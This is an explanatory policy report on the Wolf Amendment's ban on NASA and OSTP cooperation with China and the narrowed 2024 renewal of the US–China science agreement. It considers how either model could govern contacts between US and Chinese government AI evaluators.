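# The Wolf Amendment, the 2024 US–China science agreement, and rules for contacts on AI testing

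## Background: government science with China and the testing of AI models

Government scientists in the United States test artificial intelligence (AI) models for weaknesses and dangerous abilities, and several state-linked institutions in China do similar work. US law could forbid these testers to meet unless someone grants an exception, or it could permit meetings within limits. The United States has tried both approaches in other fields of government science.

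The Wolf Amendment, named after Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, is a spending restriction that Congress has re-enacted each year since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from bilateral work with China unless each activity first goes through formal certification. The US–China Science and Technology Agreement (STA), which dates from 1979, allows cooperation by default. In December 2024, the two governments renewed it for basic research but excluded critical and emerging technologies, a US government label for fields that matter to national security, including AI. Neither rule is about AI testing, but anyone drafting a rule for AI testers would probably start from one of them.

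### How the umbrella agreement works

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement (STA) on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments. Washington wanted it partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for Congress. The STA is not a treaty requiring the Senate's consent, so the executive branch can negotiate and renew it without a vote.

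Diplomats call such a document an umbrella agreement because it sets terms for cooperation that others must then arrange. It lists the kinds of activity it allows, such as exchanges of scientists and students, joint research and conferences. It contains no budget and does not require any agency to start a project. If the US Department of Energy wants to work with a Chinese ministry, the two sign their own protocol under the STA. They can then sign a more detailed accord that sets out who does what, who pays and who owns any inventions. In 2009, for example, the department and China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up a joint Clean Energy Research Center, which ran for ten years and involved more than 1,000 participants from American universities, national laboratories and industry.

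Information from any STA project becomes public unless the parties agree otherwise, and scientists from third countries may join if both sides invite them. All activities remain subject to each country's own laws, so a US official cannot cite the STA as permission to do something that Congress has forbidden, whether in the Wolf Amendment or elsewhere.

A joint commission plans and coordinates work under the science agreement. Each country appoints a co-chair, and senior officials from the technical agencies attend. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads for China, and OSTP leads for the United States even though the Wolf Amendment restricts OSTP's own dealings with China. The commission is supposed to meet every year, though the heads of the two lead bodies usually attend only every second year.

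The Congressional Research Service estimates that there are 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements below the commission. The departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services have the most. The subjects include farming, biomedical research, nuclear safety, and standards and metrology, the science of measurement. Standards and metrology seem the most relevant to AI, since the US government's AI testers work inside its standards and measurement agency. The United States has 60 science agreements of this type, with more than 2,000 sub-agreements, so the arrangement as a whole is not unique to China.

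The STA runs for a fixed term, at first five years, and lapses unless both governments renew it. It expired on 26 October 2017, and officials in Beijing did not sign an extension until the end of January 2018. That short protocol, which the U.S. Department of State published as *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), extended the STA for six months from the day after it expired, so more than half of the new term had already passed at signature. The protocol also extended the accord and agency protocols that were "coterminous" with the STA, meaning that they end when it ends. A lapse in the STA can therefore remove the legal basis for work done under those agreements.

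The two governments extended the STA again in June 2018, with amendments. American officials wanted to address China's weak enforcement of intellectual property rights, the theft of intellectual property, and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. Congress had mostly only asked for information. A 2002 defense law required the State, Defense and Commerce departments and the CIA to report every two years on what the STA did for China's economy, military and industrial base, until Congress repealed the requirement in 2016. None of these measures required an agency to get clearance from Congress before an individual meeting.

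### Riders and the power of the purse

The Wolf Amendment works by restricting how government money may be spent. Under the US Constitution, no one may draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that grants funds for stated purposes. Congress passes most appropriations for one fiscal year at a time, from 1 October to 30 September. A rider is a provision that legislators attach to such a bill, often because the bill must pass to keep agencies open. It usually provides that none of the funds in the act may go to a certain activity.

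A rider of this kind leaves the agency's general legal powers unchanged but bars it from spending money to use them. Appropriated funds normally pay for an official's salary, plane ticket and meeting room, so a ban on spending is in practice a ban on the meeting. Under the Antideficiency Act, the main statute against unauthorized spending, officials who violate the ban can face discipline up to dismissal, and criminal penalties if they do so knowingly and willfully.

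Because the rider is part of a one-year law, it normally expires with that law unless Congress worded it to be permanent. Legislators who want to keep it must put it into the next bill. Drafters tend to start from last year's text, which makes this easier, and when Congress misses the October deadline, its stopgap funding laws generally carry the old conditions forward. A rider applies only to the agencies and funds its wording covers, so a neighboring agency may remain free to do what it forbids.

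### What testers of AI do, and what they could exchange

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. The cheapest kind is the automated benchmark, in which software gives the model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. Other tests need people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe "human uplift" studies, which typically use a randomized controlled trial to measure how much AI changes what people can achieve compared with the status quo.

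Suppose a government wants to know whether a chatbot would help an untrained person carry out a delicate laboratory procedure. Testers recruit 100 people with no laboratory experience and randomly give 50 of them access to the internet and the other 50 access to both the internet and the chatbot. Everyone attempts the same harmless procedure, chosen because it requires the same skills as a dangerous one. If 10 people in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the success rates are 20% and 40%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 points, so the true effect could be trivial or alarming. Larger trials are expensive and slow, so testers in different countries have a practical reason to compare designs or pool findings.

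The information they might exchange varies greatly in sensitivity, and published methods are the least sensitive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft on uplift tests to public comment in November 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Earlier that year, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a companion draft about benchmarks. A tester in Shanghai can read the public material without meeting anyone, though a meeting would allow discussion of how to apply it.

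Evaluators keep some test questions private because a developer who obtains them can train a model on the answers, and a high score then means little. Questions about weapons or hacking may also reveal what the people who wrote them know. An executive order of June 2026 directs US security agencies to use a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the institutions on both sides, links the secrecy to a fear that public thresholds would reveal information about American cyber operations.

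Test results fall somewhere between the two. Sharing an overall score does little harm, but a precise account of how to defeat a model's safeguards is close to a set of instructions for an attacker. The last category is incident reports, which describe something that went wrong. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as AI incidents. A warning about a fault that might recur in other laboratories could be the most useful thing one government passes to another. But NIST still lists the sharing of incident information as future work, so American testers have no settled domestic practice to extend abroad.

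An evaluation contact is any exchange between US and Chinese government-linked testers about methods, results or incidents. Examples include a video call about a published draft and the handover of a confidential test set.

### CAISI and CnAISDA

The obvious American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older acronym still appears in NIST's own listings.

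NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's remit, which is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The center also assesses "adversary" systems, including for hidden backdoors, and has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has no power to license a model or stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it test their models by agreement. The Asia Society study considers the center the US government's largest store of expertise in such testing, but an awkward diplomatic partner for China because its staff also produce the sometimes politicized official verdicts on Chinese models.

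CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The first lost the job within days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. The center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, which puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The story also says the center has stopped publishing its research, which seems too broad. Members of Congress asked in August why it had stopped publishing reports on particular AI systems, but the NIST news list shows that it was still publishing guidance on methods in November.

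Control of the staff is also unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Wolf Amendment restricts OSTP but does not name NIST, so it could begin to apply to CAISI's leaders if they work as part of OSTP or on its budget.

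The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. China was not part of the international network of AI safety institutes when it began, and Meinhardt and Webster, in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, interpret the new body as an attempt to gain a say in international discussions. The fullest account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), describes a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represented China in conversations abroad and also advised the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; the computer scientist Andrew Yao; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Its contact address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders say they have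 the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

CnAISDA does not itself test models, but some of its members do. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identifies two. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, runs a platform called Fangsheng that tests models for gender bias, violent content and offenses against "public order and morality". The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built SALAD-Bench, which is closer to CAISI's concerns because it includes tests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This work appears to be continuing, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new round. CnAISDA also organized a closed-door session on evaluation and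 standards in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

The two bodies are therefore not close counterparts. CAISI is a government office whose staff run tests and whose statements carry official weight. CnAISDA can convene respected experts, but a US official who wanted to discuss a test result would probably need someone from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory, and one who wanted a commitment would need a ministry. CnAISDA's membership is a further complication, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to the network, has been on the US Entity List since 2025. American exporters need a license to send certain goods and technology to organizations on that list, which is run by the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department. The two sides have had little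 contact in any case. The Asia Society study, written after the May 2026 summit at which Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI, concluded that US officials, including CAISI's, had not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

### The two models side by side

A categorical exclusion forbids contact with a country unless an exception applies. A scoped renewal keeps an agreement in force but narrows the subjects it covers and adds protections. If a subject is removed, the agreement no longer covers work on it, but that work is illegal only if another law forbids it.

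| | Categorical exclusion | Scoped renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No contact | Contact on the agreed subjects |
| What an agency must do | Obtain an exception for the activity | Stay within the subjects and follow the protections |
| Main example | Wolf Amendment | 2024 renewal of the STA |
| Legal form | Rider to a US spending law | Agreement between two governments |
| Who must act to keep it | Congress, each year | Both governments, at the end of each term |

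## What the Wolf Amendment forbids and how exceptions are granted

### Bolden's trip and the first rider

NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, traveled to China in October 2010 to explore possible cooperation in civil space. President Barack Obama wanted closer ties with Beijing, and the White House supported the trip. China had begun sending astronauts into orbit in 2003, and in 2007 a Chinese vice minister had expressed interest in joining the International Space Station. But China had also destroyed a satellite in a weapons test that year, which raised doubts abroad about its intentions in space. Frank Wolf, who soon became chair of the House subcommittee that writes the budgets of NASA and OSTP, opposed the visit.

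Supporters and opponents of the amendment disagree about what turned that objection into a law. *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) presents both versions. Dan Hart, a veteran of several space companies who favors repeal, traces the amendment to a personal quarrel, citing Bolden's 2021 recollection that Wolf had threatened to make NASA "pay" for the trip. Dean Cheng, an analyst who wants to keep the amendment, blames NASA, because Bolden had refused to brief Congress on his visits to China.

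In a foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), Wolf gives his reasons as China's human rights abuses, its lack of transparency and its efforts to acquire foreign technology for military use. He thought it wrong to spend billions on American research and then let it pass to a country that stole such work. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China* had already described him in 2011 as a long-standing opponent of cooperation on human rights grounds. However, the first version of the law mentioned neither human rights nor technology.

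That version took effect on 15 April 2011, as section 1340 of an act that funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year. It barred NASA and OSTP from spending money on bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA facilities. No official could grant an exception, so any such activity, even a single meeting, required a later law that specifically authorized it.

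### The Holdren dispute

The ban was awkward for OSTP because the science agreement names it as the lead US agency. OSTP's director, John Holdren, had signed an extension of the agreement in January 2011, three months before Congress cut off funding for bilateral work. In May, Holdren went ahead with a series of meetings with Chinese officials in Washington.

On 6 May Holdren opened and closed the US–China Dialogue on Innovation Policy, a forum under the agreement's joint commission, and met China's minister of science and technology, Wan Gang. Two days later OSTP hosted a dinner for Chinese dignitaries. On 9 and 10 May Holdren spoke several times at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a broader meeting that the State and Treasury departments convened. OSTP put its total costs at about $3,500, including the dinner and nine employees' time. In some of the talks OSTP was complaining more than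 collaborating, since it wanted to persuade China to abandon discriminatory rules on procurement and intellectual property.

Wolf wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 11 May, the day after the meetings ended. GAO audits the executive branch for Congress and issues legal opinions on the use of appropriated money. Its lawyer Thomas Armstrong later explained the finding to a House subcommittee, and his published testimony, *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Armstrong, 2011), reproduces the full opinion of 11 October. GAO thought the wording plainly barred OSTP from using its funds to coordinate with China "in any way", and Holdren and his staff had taken a direct and substantive part in the talks.

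The spending therefore also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than the amount available to them. When Congress prohibits a use of funds, the amount available for that use is zero, so on this reasoning even a much cheaper dinner would have broken the law.

OSTP did not dispute that the ban covered its meetings, but argued that applying it to them was unconstitutional. The Justice Department agreed. Its *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), dated 19 September, confirmed advice its lawyers had already given OSTP. They reasoned that the President has exclusive power to conduct diplomacy, which includes deciding when to talk to a foreign government, what to discuss and whom to send. Congress may refuse to fund an activity or attach conditions to the money, but it may not use a condition to control a presidential power that it could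 not control directly. The lawyers concluded that Holdren was acting as the President's chosen diplomat when he discussed science policy or possible agreements with Chinese officials, so Congress could not stop him by restricting OSTP's budget.

The department extended this protection to the work needed to support a meeting. Staff could prepare papers, book travel, hire translators and rent rooms, and OSTP could offer small gifts and meals to Chinese delegations. Holdren could also meet Chinese technical experts to discuss a joint response to the nuclear crisis then under way in Japan.

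However, the department thought the ban was valid for some other work, because Congress may restrict spending on carrying out an agreement that diplomats have already negotiated. For example, if OSTP and China agreed on energy-efficiency benchmarks and American businesses then held a conference on how to meet them, Congress could, in the department's view, refuse to pay for OSTP's part in the conference. But it could not refuse to pay for a review of how well the agreement had worked if OSTP needed the review to prepare for its next talks with China.

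The GAO and Justice Department opinions do not directly contradict each other, because GAO declined to rule on whether the law was constitutional, which it regarded as a matter for the courts, and applied the law as written. It knew of no court that had considered the provision. GAO works for Congress and the Justice Department for the President, and each opinion protected the power of its own branch. Both opinions concern the 2011 text, which had no procedure for exceptions. The Justice Department's reasoning would probably still apply, because a duty to notify Congress 30 days before a diplomatic meeting also limits the President's choice of when to talk and whom to send.

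Congress had a simpler remedy, which was to cut OSTP's budget. In July 2011, before either opinion appeared, the House Appropriations Committee approved $3 million for OSTP, down from $6.6 million the year before. The proposed cut was about a thousand times the cost of the meetings. According to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*, Wolf's subcommittee justified the cut by saying that OSTP's "disregard" for the ban showed a lack of respect for Congress. SpaceNews reported that Wolf also asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", although that department had already advised OSTP that the talks were lawful. In the debate that Hart and colleagues published, Cheng writes that Congress did reduce OSTP's budget and reinforced the restrictions.

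Cheng also believes that Holdren held the meetings to challenge Congress. That may be partly right, but Holdren also had an ordinary reason to attend. The innovation dialogue had existed since 2010, and OSTP's role under the science agreement included representing the United States in such talks.

### The current text

Congress has kept the ban since 2011, but starting with the spending act for fiscal year 2012, it has let the agencies certify exceptions themselves. The latest enacted version is section 526 of the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. In January 2026, the House passed the act 397 to 28 and the Senate passed it 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

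The fiscal year ended on 30 September without a new act to replace the January one. Congress instead passed a stopgap that extends the old funding, with its conditions, until 11 December 2026. The bill text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), excludes two provisions of the January act from the extension, but not section 526. President Trump has signed the stopgap, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections* reported, so the ban remains in force for now.

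The Space Review's *Defanging the Wolf Amendment* reprints the provision from a 2019 House spending bill. That version has the same section number as the current one and almost the same text. The main difference is that it also covered the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy. The provision still covered the council when Hart and colleagues wrote in July 2025, but Congress left the council out of the 2026 act.

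| | Act of April 2011 | House bill of 2019 | Act of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 1340 | 526 | 526 |
| Bodies restricted | NASA, OSTP | NASA, OSTP, National Space Council | NASA, OSTP |
| Route to an exception | A new law | A new law or a certification | A new law or a certification |
| Notice to Congress | No procedure | 30 days | 30 days |
| FBI's role | None | Agency consults it and sends it the certification | Agency consults it and sends it the certification |
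| Human rights test | None | Yes | Yes |

Subsection (a) of the current text contains the main ban. It bars NASA and OSTP from using money from that year's act to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any "policy, program, order, or contract of any kind" through which they would work bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company. Because the ban covers planning, an OSTP employee who spends an afternoon drafting a proposal for a joint program has already used restricted funds. The ban applies to working together "in any way", so there is no minimum size, and there is no exemption for basic research, short conversations or work in which no money changes hands.

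The Justice Department concluded in 2011 that the ban covers only arrangements with China that are both bilateral and in some sense cooperative. OSTP, for example, sits on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can impose security conditions on a Chinese buyer. The department did not think Congress had meant to stop that work, since a regulator who sets conditions for a company is not collaborating with it.

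Subsection (b) forbids using funds to host "official Chinese visitors" at facilities that NASA owns or uses. This part does not contain the word "bilateral", so a conference with participants from 20 countries may be lawful under subsection (a) but could still violate subsection (b) if it takes place at a NASA center. The text does not explain who counts as an official visitor.

For an exception under subsection (c), NASA or OSTP must certify that the activity will pose "no risk" of giving China, or a company it owns, any technology or information that matters to national security or "economic security". Read literally, this is very strict, because almost any scientific conversation carries some risk of passing on something useful, and "economic security" could cover a wide range of commercial knowledge. The certifying official must rule out the risk altogether, even if the likely benefits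 are much larger.

The human rights test is much easier to meet. The agency must certify that the activity will not involve "knowing interactions" with officials whom the United States has determined to be directly involved in human rights violations. An American scientist does not break this condition by unknowingly meeting such an official, or by meeting an official whom Washington only suspects. The provision is narrow given how much weight Wolf placed on human rights, since it bars knowing contact with certain officials but does not make cooperation depend on China's general record.

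Under subsection (d), the agency must send its certification to the House and Senate appropriations committees and to the FBI at least 30 days before the activity. The certification must describe the activity's purpose, agenda, major participants, location and timing. The agency therefore has to know most of the details a month ahead, which is practical for a conference with a fixed program but awkward for an urgent exchange.

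Several accounts overstate the FBI's role. Wolf's foreword and the Select Committee's own summary both say the FBI certifies an activity, and Hart writes that an agency needs the bureau's concurrence. Under section 526, the agency itself certifies the activity after "consultation" with the FBI. The bureau has no formal veto, and the committees do not have to vote or reply. An agency would probably still hesitate to proceed if the FBI or the committees objected, since the committees decide its budget for the following year and have already punished OSTP once.

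Section 532 of the same act applies to a wider group of agencies. It requires NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department to report quarterly to the appropriations committees on their employees' official travel to China, including the purpose of each trip. A CAISI employee's official trip to Beijing would appear in Commerce's report but would not need a certification under the Wolf Amendment.

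### What remains lawful

Section 526 restricts how NASA may spend its money, and NASA passes the restriction on to universities and contractors through the terms of its grants and contracts. The restriction is especially important to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) because it runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for NASA. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* gives rules for applying the ban to everyday research.

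Most importantly, the ban depends on affiliation rather than nationality. A Chinese citizen employed by Caltech or JPL may work on a NASA project, while an American citizen who works for a Chinese state institution falls under the ban. Caltech also forbids its own employees to hold positions at Chinese institutions, even as unpaid advisers or adjunct professors. Its rules for outside scientists with two jobs are less consistent. A co-investigator with posts at both a Chinese and a non-Chinese university may join a NASA project through the non-Chinese one, but a visiting researcher at an American university who also holds a post at a Chinese one may not work on NASA projects at all.

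Caltech considers a company Chinese-owned if the Chinese state owns it or if it is incorporated under Chinese law, and it counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. This definition would seem to include an American firm's subsidiary in Shanghai but exclude a firm that private Chinese investors own and have incorporated outside China.

Work becomes multilateral, and generally lawful, when a third country takes part. A scientist at JPL and one at an institute in Beijing may not write a paper together as part of their official duties, but they may if another co-author belongs to an institution in France, for example. Adding more American universities does not help, because the work still involves only two countries. The rule is easy to apply, but it is less clear that it protects anything, because the French co-author's presence does not reduce what the Beijing institute could learn from the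 JPL scientist.

Public information can be shared in both directions. Chinese institutions can download NASA's published data, and American researchers can use publicly available Chinese data, but they may not make a written or oral agreement with a Chinese organization to get non-public data. Scientists on an international team can accept Chinese data through the team's shared archive. A Caltech researcher may review a Chinese author's paper for a journal based outside China. Contracting officers may buy standard commercial goods from Chinese companies because an ordinary purchase involves no collaboration.

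NASA money can pay for a trip to an international conference in China, but the traveler may not discuss bilateral projects there. A JPL employee on such a trip may not stop at a Chinese university to give a talk. Caltech researchers can invite a speaker from a Chinese state laboratory to a conference that NASA partly funds if the meeting is multilateral and takes place away from JPL and other NASA sites. Researchers may also write to Chinese government bodies to encourage them to join an international working group. Caltech advises them to use the group's name and, if possible, its letterhead, so that nobody mistakes the letter for a bilateral approach.

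The Wolf Amendment applies only to the agencies it names. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has often dealt with Chinese counterparts on space weather and meteorology, as Cheng notes, and a US military squadron that tracks objects in orbit warns China of possible collisions. But agencies outside the amendment may face other restrictions. Since 2000, for example, Congress has forbidden the Defense Department to hold exchanges with the Chinese military that would cause "inappropriate exposure" in 12 operational areas.

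The White House budget office proposed a broader restriction in May 2026. It would bar the use of federal award money for bilateral or multilateral collaboration with "foreign adversary" countries and certain other countries and entities, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). The budget office cited the Wolf Amendment as a precedent, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) finds little similarity between the two. The proposal would cover awards from every agency and restrict multilateral collaboration, which the Wolf Amendment allows. However, it would apply only to grants, cooperative agreements and similar awards, so it would not by itself stop an agency's own employees from meeting Chinese officials.

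The stopgap law delayed the proposal's planned start from October to December 2026, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' summary of a Washington Post report. The public had sent in nearly half a million comments by August, and the Post found that about 88% of the 50,000 it analyzed were negative.

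### One certification from start to finish

China's Chang'e 5 mission returned about 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil to Earth in December 2020. In 2023 the Chinese space agency invited scientists from other countries to apply to borrow samples. American planetary scientists were interested, but many depended on NASA grants.

A loan would almost certainly count as bilateral, because the borrower would have to reach an agreement with a Chinese state body. Caltech's guidance rules out such agreements even for data. NASA could have waited for Congress to pass a special law, but certification was the realistic option.

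The case was relatively easy under the "no risk" test because the valuable material would travel to the United States, and the main thing sent to China would be an application describing the proposed research. NASA also had to consider whether applicants would knowingly deal with officials implicated in human rights abuses. It had to consult the FBI and then send the bureau and the two committees a description of the activity at least 30 days in advance.

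In late 2023 NASA told researchers that it had made the certification and that they could apply. The clearance covered only the Chang'e 5 samples, so a NASA-funded scientist who developed a wider project with the Chinese laboratory would still have broken the terms of the grant. In April 2025 the Chinese space agency announced that seven institutions in six countries would receive samples. The two American institutions were Brown University and Stony Brook University.

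Hart cites NASA's effort to obtain lunar samples as an example of useless bureaucracy, and asks whether anyone truly feared that rocks from China would endanger national security. (Hart refers to Chang'e 6, but that mission flew in 2024, so the 2023 clearance cannot have concerned it.) The complaint is fair for incoming rocks, but the procedure did allow the research to go ahead, and the same form would have had a more obvious purpose if China had asked for American instruments or unpublished data in return.

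Even informal contact can require a certification, as another lunar case shows. When China's Chang'e 4 spacecraft was about to land on the Moon, NASA wanted to observe the site with its Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. Patrick Besha, a NASA adviser quoted in The Space Review, described the coordination as informal. NASA told the Chinese side that its orbiter would be passing around the time of the landing and asked whether they could do something together. There was no formal agreement, but NASA still went through the notification process for this contact, and the permission ended with that mission.

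NASA has rarely made such certifications, fewer than 50 in total according to the Select Committee. Brian Weeden, then at the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, told The Space Review that agencies were reluctant to ask because many members of Congress were so critical of any contact with China. Mike Gold, who chaired a federal advisory committee on commercial space transport, said the procedure did not amount to a prohibition and called consultation with the FBI and notice to Congress "common sense steps". The steps are not difficult on paper, but an official who takes them has to alert the committees most likely to object.

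### The Kepler conference

Officials have sometimes applied the ban to people it probably does not cover. In autumn 2013, NASA officials refused to let Chinese applicants attend an upcoming conference at the agency's Ames Research Center in California. The conference was about results from Kepler, a NASA space telescope that searched for planets around other stars. Kulacki (2013), in *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation*, attributes the refusal to the officials' interpretation of the intent of Wolf's law.

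The obstacle was the rule on hosting "official Chinese visitors" at NASA facilities. The main ban did not apply, because an open scientific conference is not a bilateral activity. An astronomer who attends a talk on planets is not obviously an official visitor, even if a Chinese state university pays the astronomer's salary, and someone who merely holds a Chinese passport is even less likely to be one.

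The staff at Ames had reason to be nervous. Earlier that year, Wolf had severely criticized the center's leaders for allowing young Chinese engineers to attend a session of the International Space University there in 2009, two years before the ban existed. Officials who wrongly turned away a Chinese student could expect some complaints from scientists, but if they wrongly admitted one, they could expect to hear from Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that set NASA's budget.

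In this case the scientists' complaints worked. Two prominent American researchers announced that they would boycott the conference if the Chinese applicants could not attend. Wolf wrote a sharp letter, and NASA then invited the applicants to reapply. Bolden insisted that NASA "did not reverse itself" and suggested that the confusion was related to the government shutdown that October. Even if the shutdown played a part, the law had not changed between NASA's refusal and its new invitation.

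Bolden also complained that the terms were "a lot more restrictive than Congress thinks they are" and predicted more incidents of the same kind. Around the same time, NASA resumed work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity. They had first signed an agreement on this work in 1997, and NASA had suspended the work after the 2011 ban. Bolden said the decision to resume came out of a conversation with Wolf.

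Kulacki, a critic of the law who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that Wolf had violated the ban himself by agreeing to this, and that NASA officials could no longer know what was legal without asking him. The first claim goes too far, because by 2013 a certification could have made the geodesy work lawful, a possibility Kulacki does not discuss. The second claim is stronger, because section 526 still does not define "bilaterally" or "official Chinese visitors", and officials can no longer settle doubtful cases by asking Wolf, who left Congress in 2015.

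## What the 2024 renewal kept, dropped and added

### From the 2018 renewal to the signing in Beijing

The science agreement has changed far more in recent years than the wording of the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has left almost unchanged. The two governments took about 16 months to settle the agreement's current terms, and in that time they temporarily extended the old agreement twice before it lapsed.

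The 2024 renewal started from the 2018 version of the agreement, which the first Trump administration had renewed for five years with a new annex on intellectual property. By the time that term ended on 27 August 2023, some Republicans in Congress opposed any renewal. According to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*, Representative Elise Stefanik and other lawmakers wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken in June 2023 to argue against one. They objected to joint projects between the Agriculture Department and Chinese institutions that involved dual-use (civilian and military) technologies, including technology for analyzing drone images to manage irrigation.

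The State Department put off the decision by asking Beijing for six more months while it sought "authority to undertake negotiations", the formal authorization American diplomats need before they negotiate an international agreement, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US seeks to extend China science accord but only briefly for now* (2023). The department added that a short extension did not commit it to a long one. Even John Holdren, whose talks with Chinese officials had led to the dispute of 2011, thought Washington should make clear its concerns, including human rights and the theft of intellectual property and defense information, according to Axios' *U.S. seeks short-term extension to science and tech agreement with China* (2023).

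The first extension, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023), took effect on 31 August 2023, four days after the old term ended. A second followed in February 2024 and ran out on 27 August 2024. The negotiators had not finished by then, so the agreement lapsed. Some accounts wrongly date the lapse to 2023, including *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024), a news brief from the American Institute of Physics. The Congressional Research Service gives the 2024 date. The renewal supports that date, because the two governments backdated the new term to 27 August 2024, and a lapse in 2023 would have left a year uncovered.

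Existing work continued during the gap. A State Department official said there had been no "abrupt cessation" of any activity, according to Reuters' *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China; Republicans cry foul* (2024). The original agreement's final article, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, helps explain this. Under that article, the end of the STA does not affect the validity or duration of accords made under it. A project with its own accord running to 2026 could therefore continue, but an accord written to end with the STA would have expired.

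The two governments signed the renewal in Beijing on 13 December 2024, five weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration. The night before, 14 Republican lawmakers had asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to wait. They argued that signing would "tie the hands" of the new administration, which might prefer to leave the agreement or negotiate a better one. The timing probably did matter. Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist at Villanova University who supports the agreement, doubted that the Trump administration would have renewed it. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*U.S. and China renew science and tech pact*, 2024) that Biden's officials seemed to have added safeguards to make the agreement "palatable to the next group".

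Congress had no formal part in the decision. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2024 would have required the State Department to send Congress the full text and a detailed justification at least 15 days before a renewal took effect, but it had not become law when the two sides signed. The department did not publish the protocol until April 2025, as number 24-1213 in its treaty series, and for the four months before that, nearly everything written about the new terms relied on what officials had told reporters.

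### A narrower agreement

The table compares the renewal with the original agreement and the 2018 annex.

| | 1979 text and 2018 annex | 2024 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Government agencies, universities and "other entities" | The two governments |
| Subjects | Seven named fields, any others by agreement, and scholarly exchange | Basic research in the hard sciences |
| Researchers | Best efforts to help with entry, exit and access | The same promise, plus a clause against arbitrary detention and exit bans |
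| Data | Best efforts to provide access | A new annex on transparency and reciprocity |
| Disputes | No procedure in the 1979 text | A resolution procedure and a termination clause |
| Intellectual property | The 2018 annex on dividing rights | Builds on the 2018 annex |

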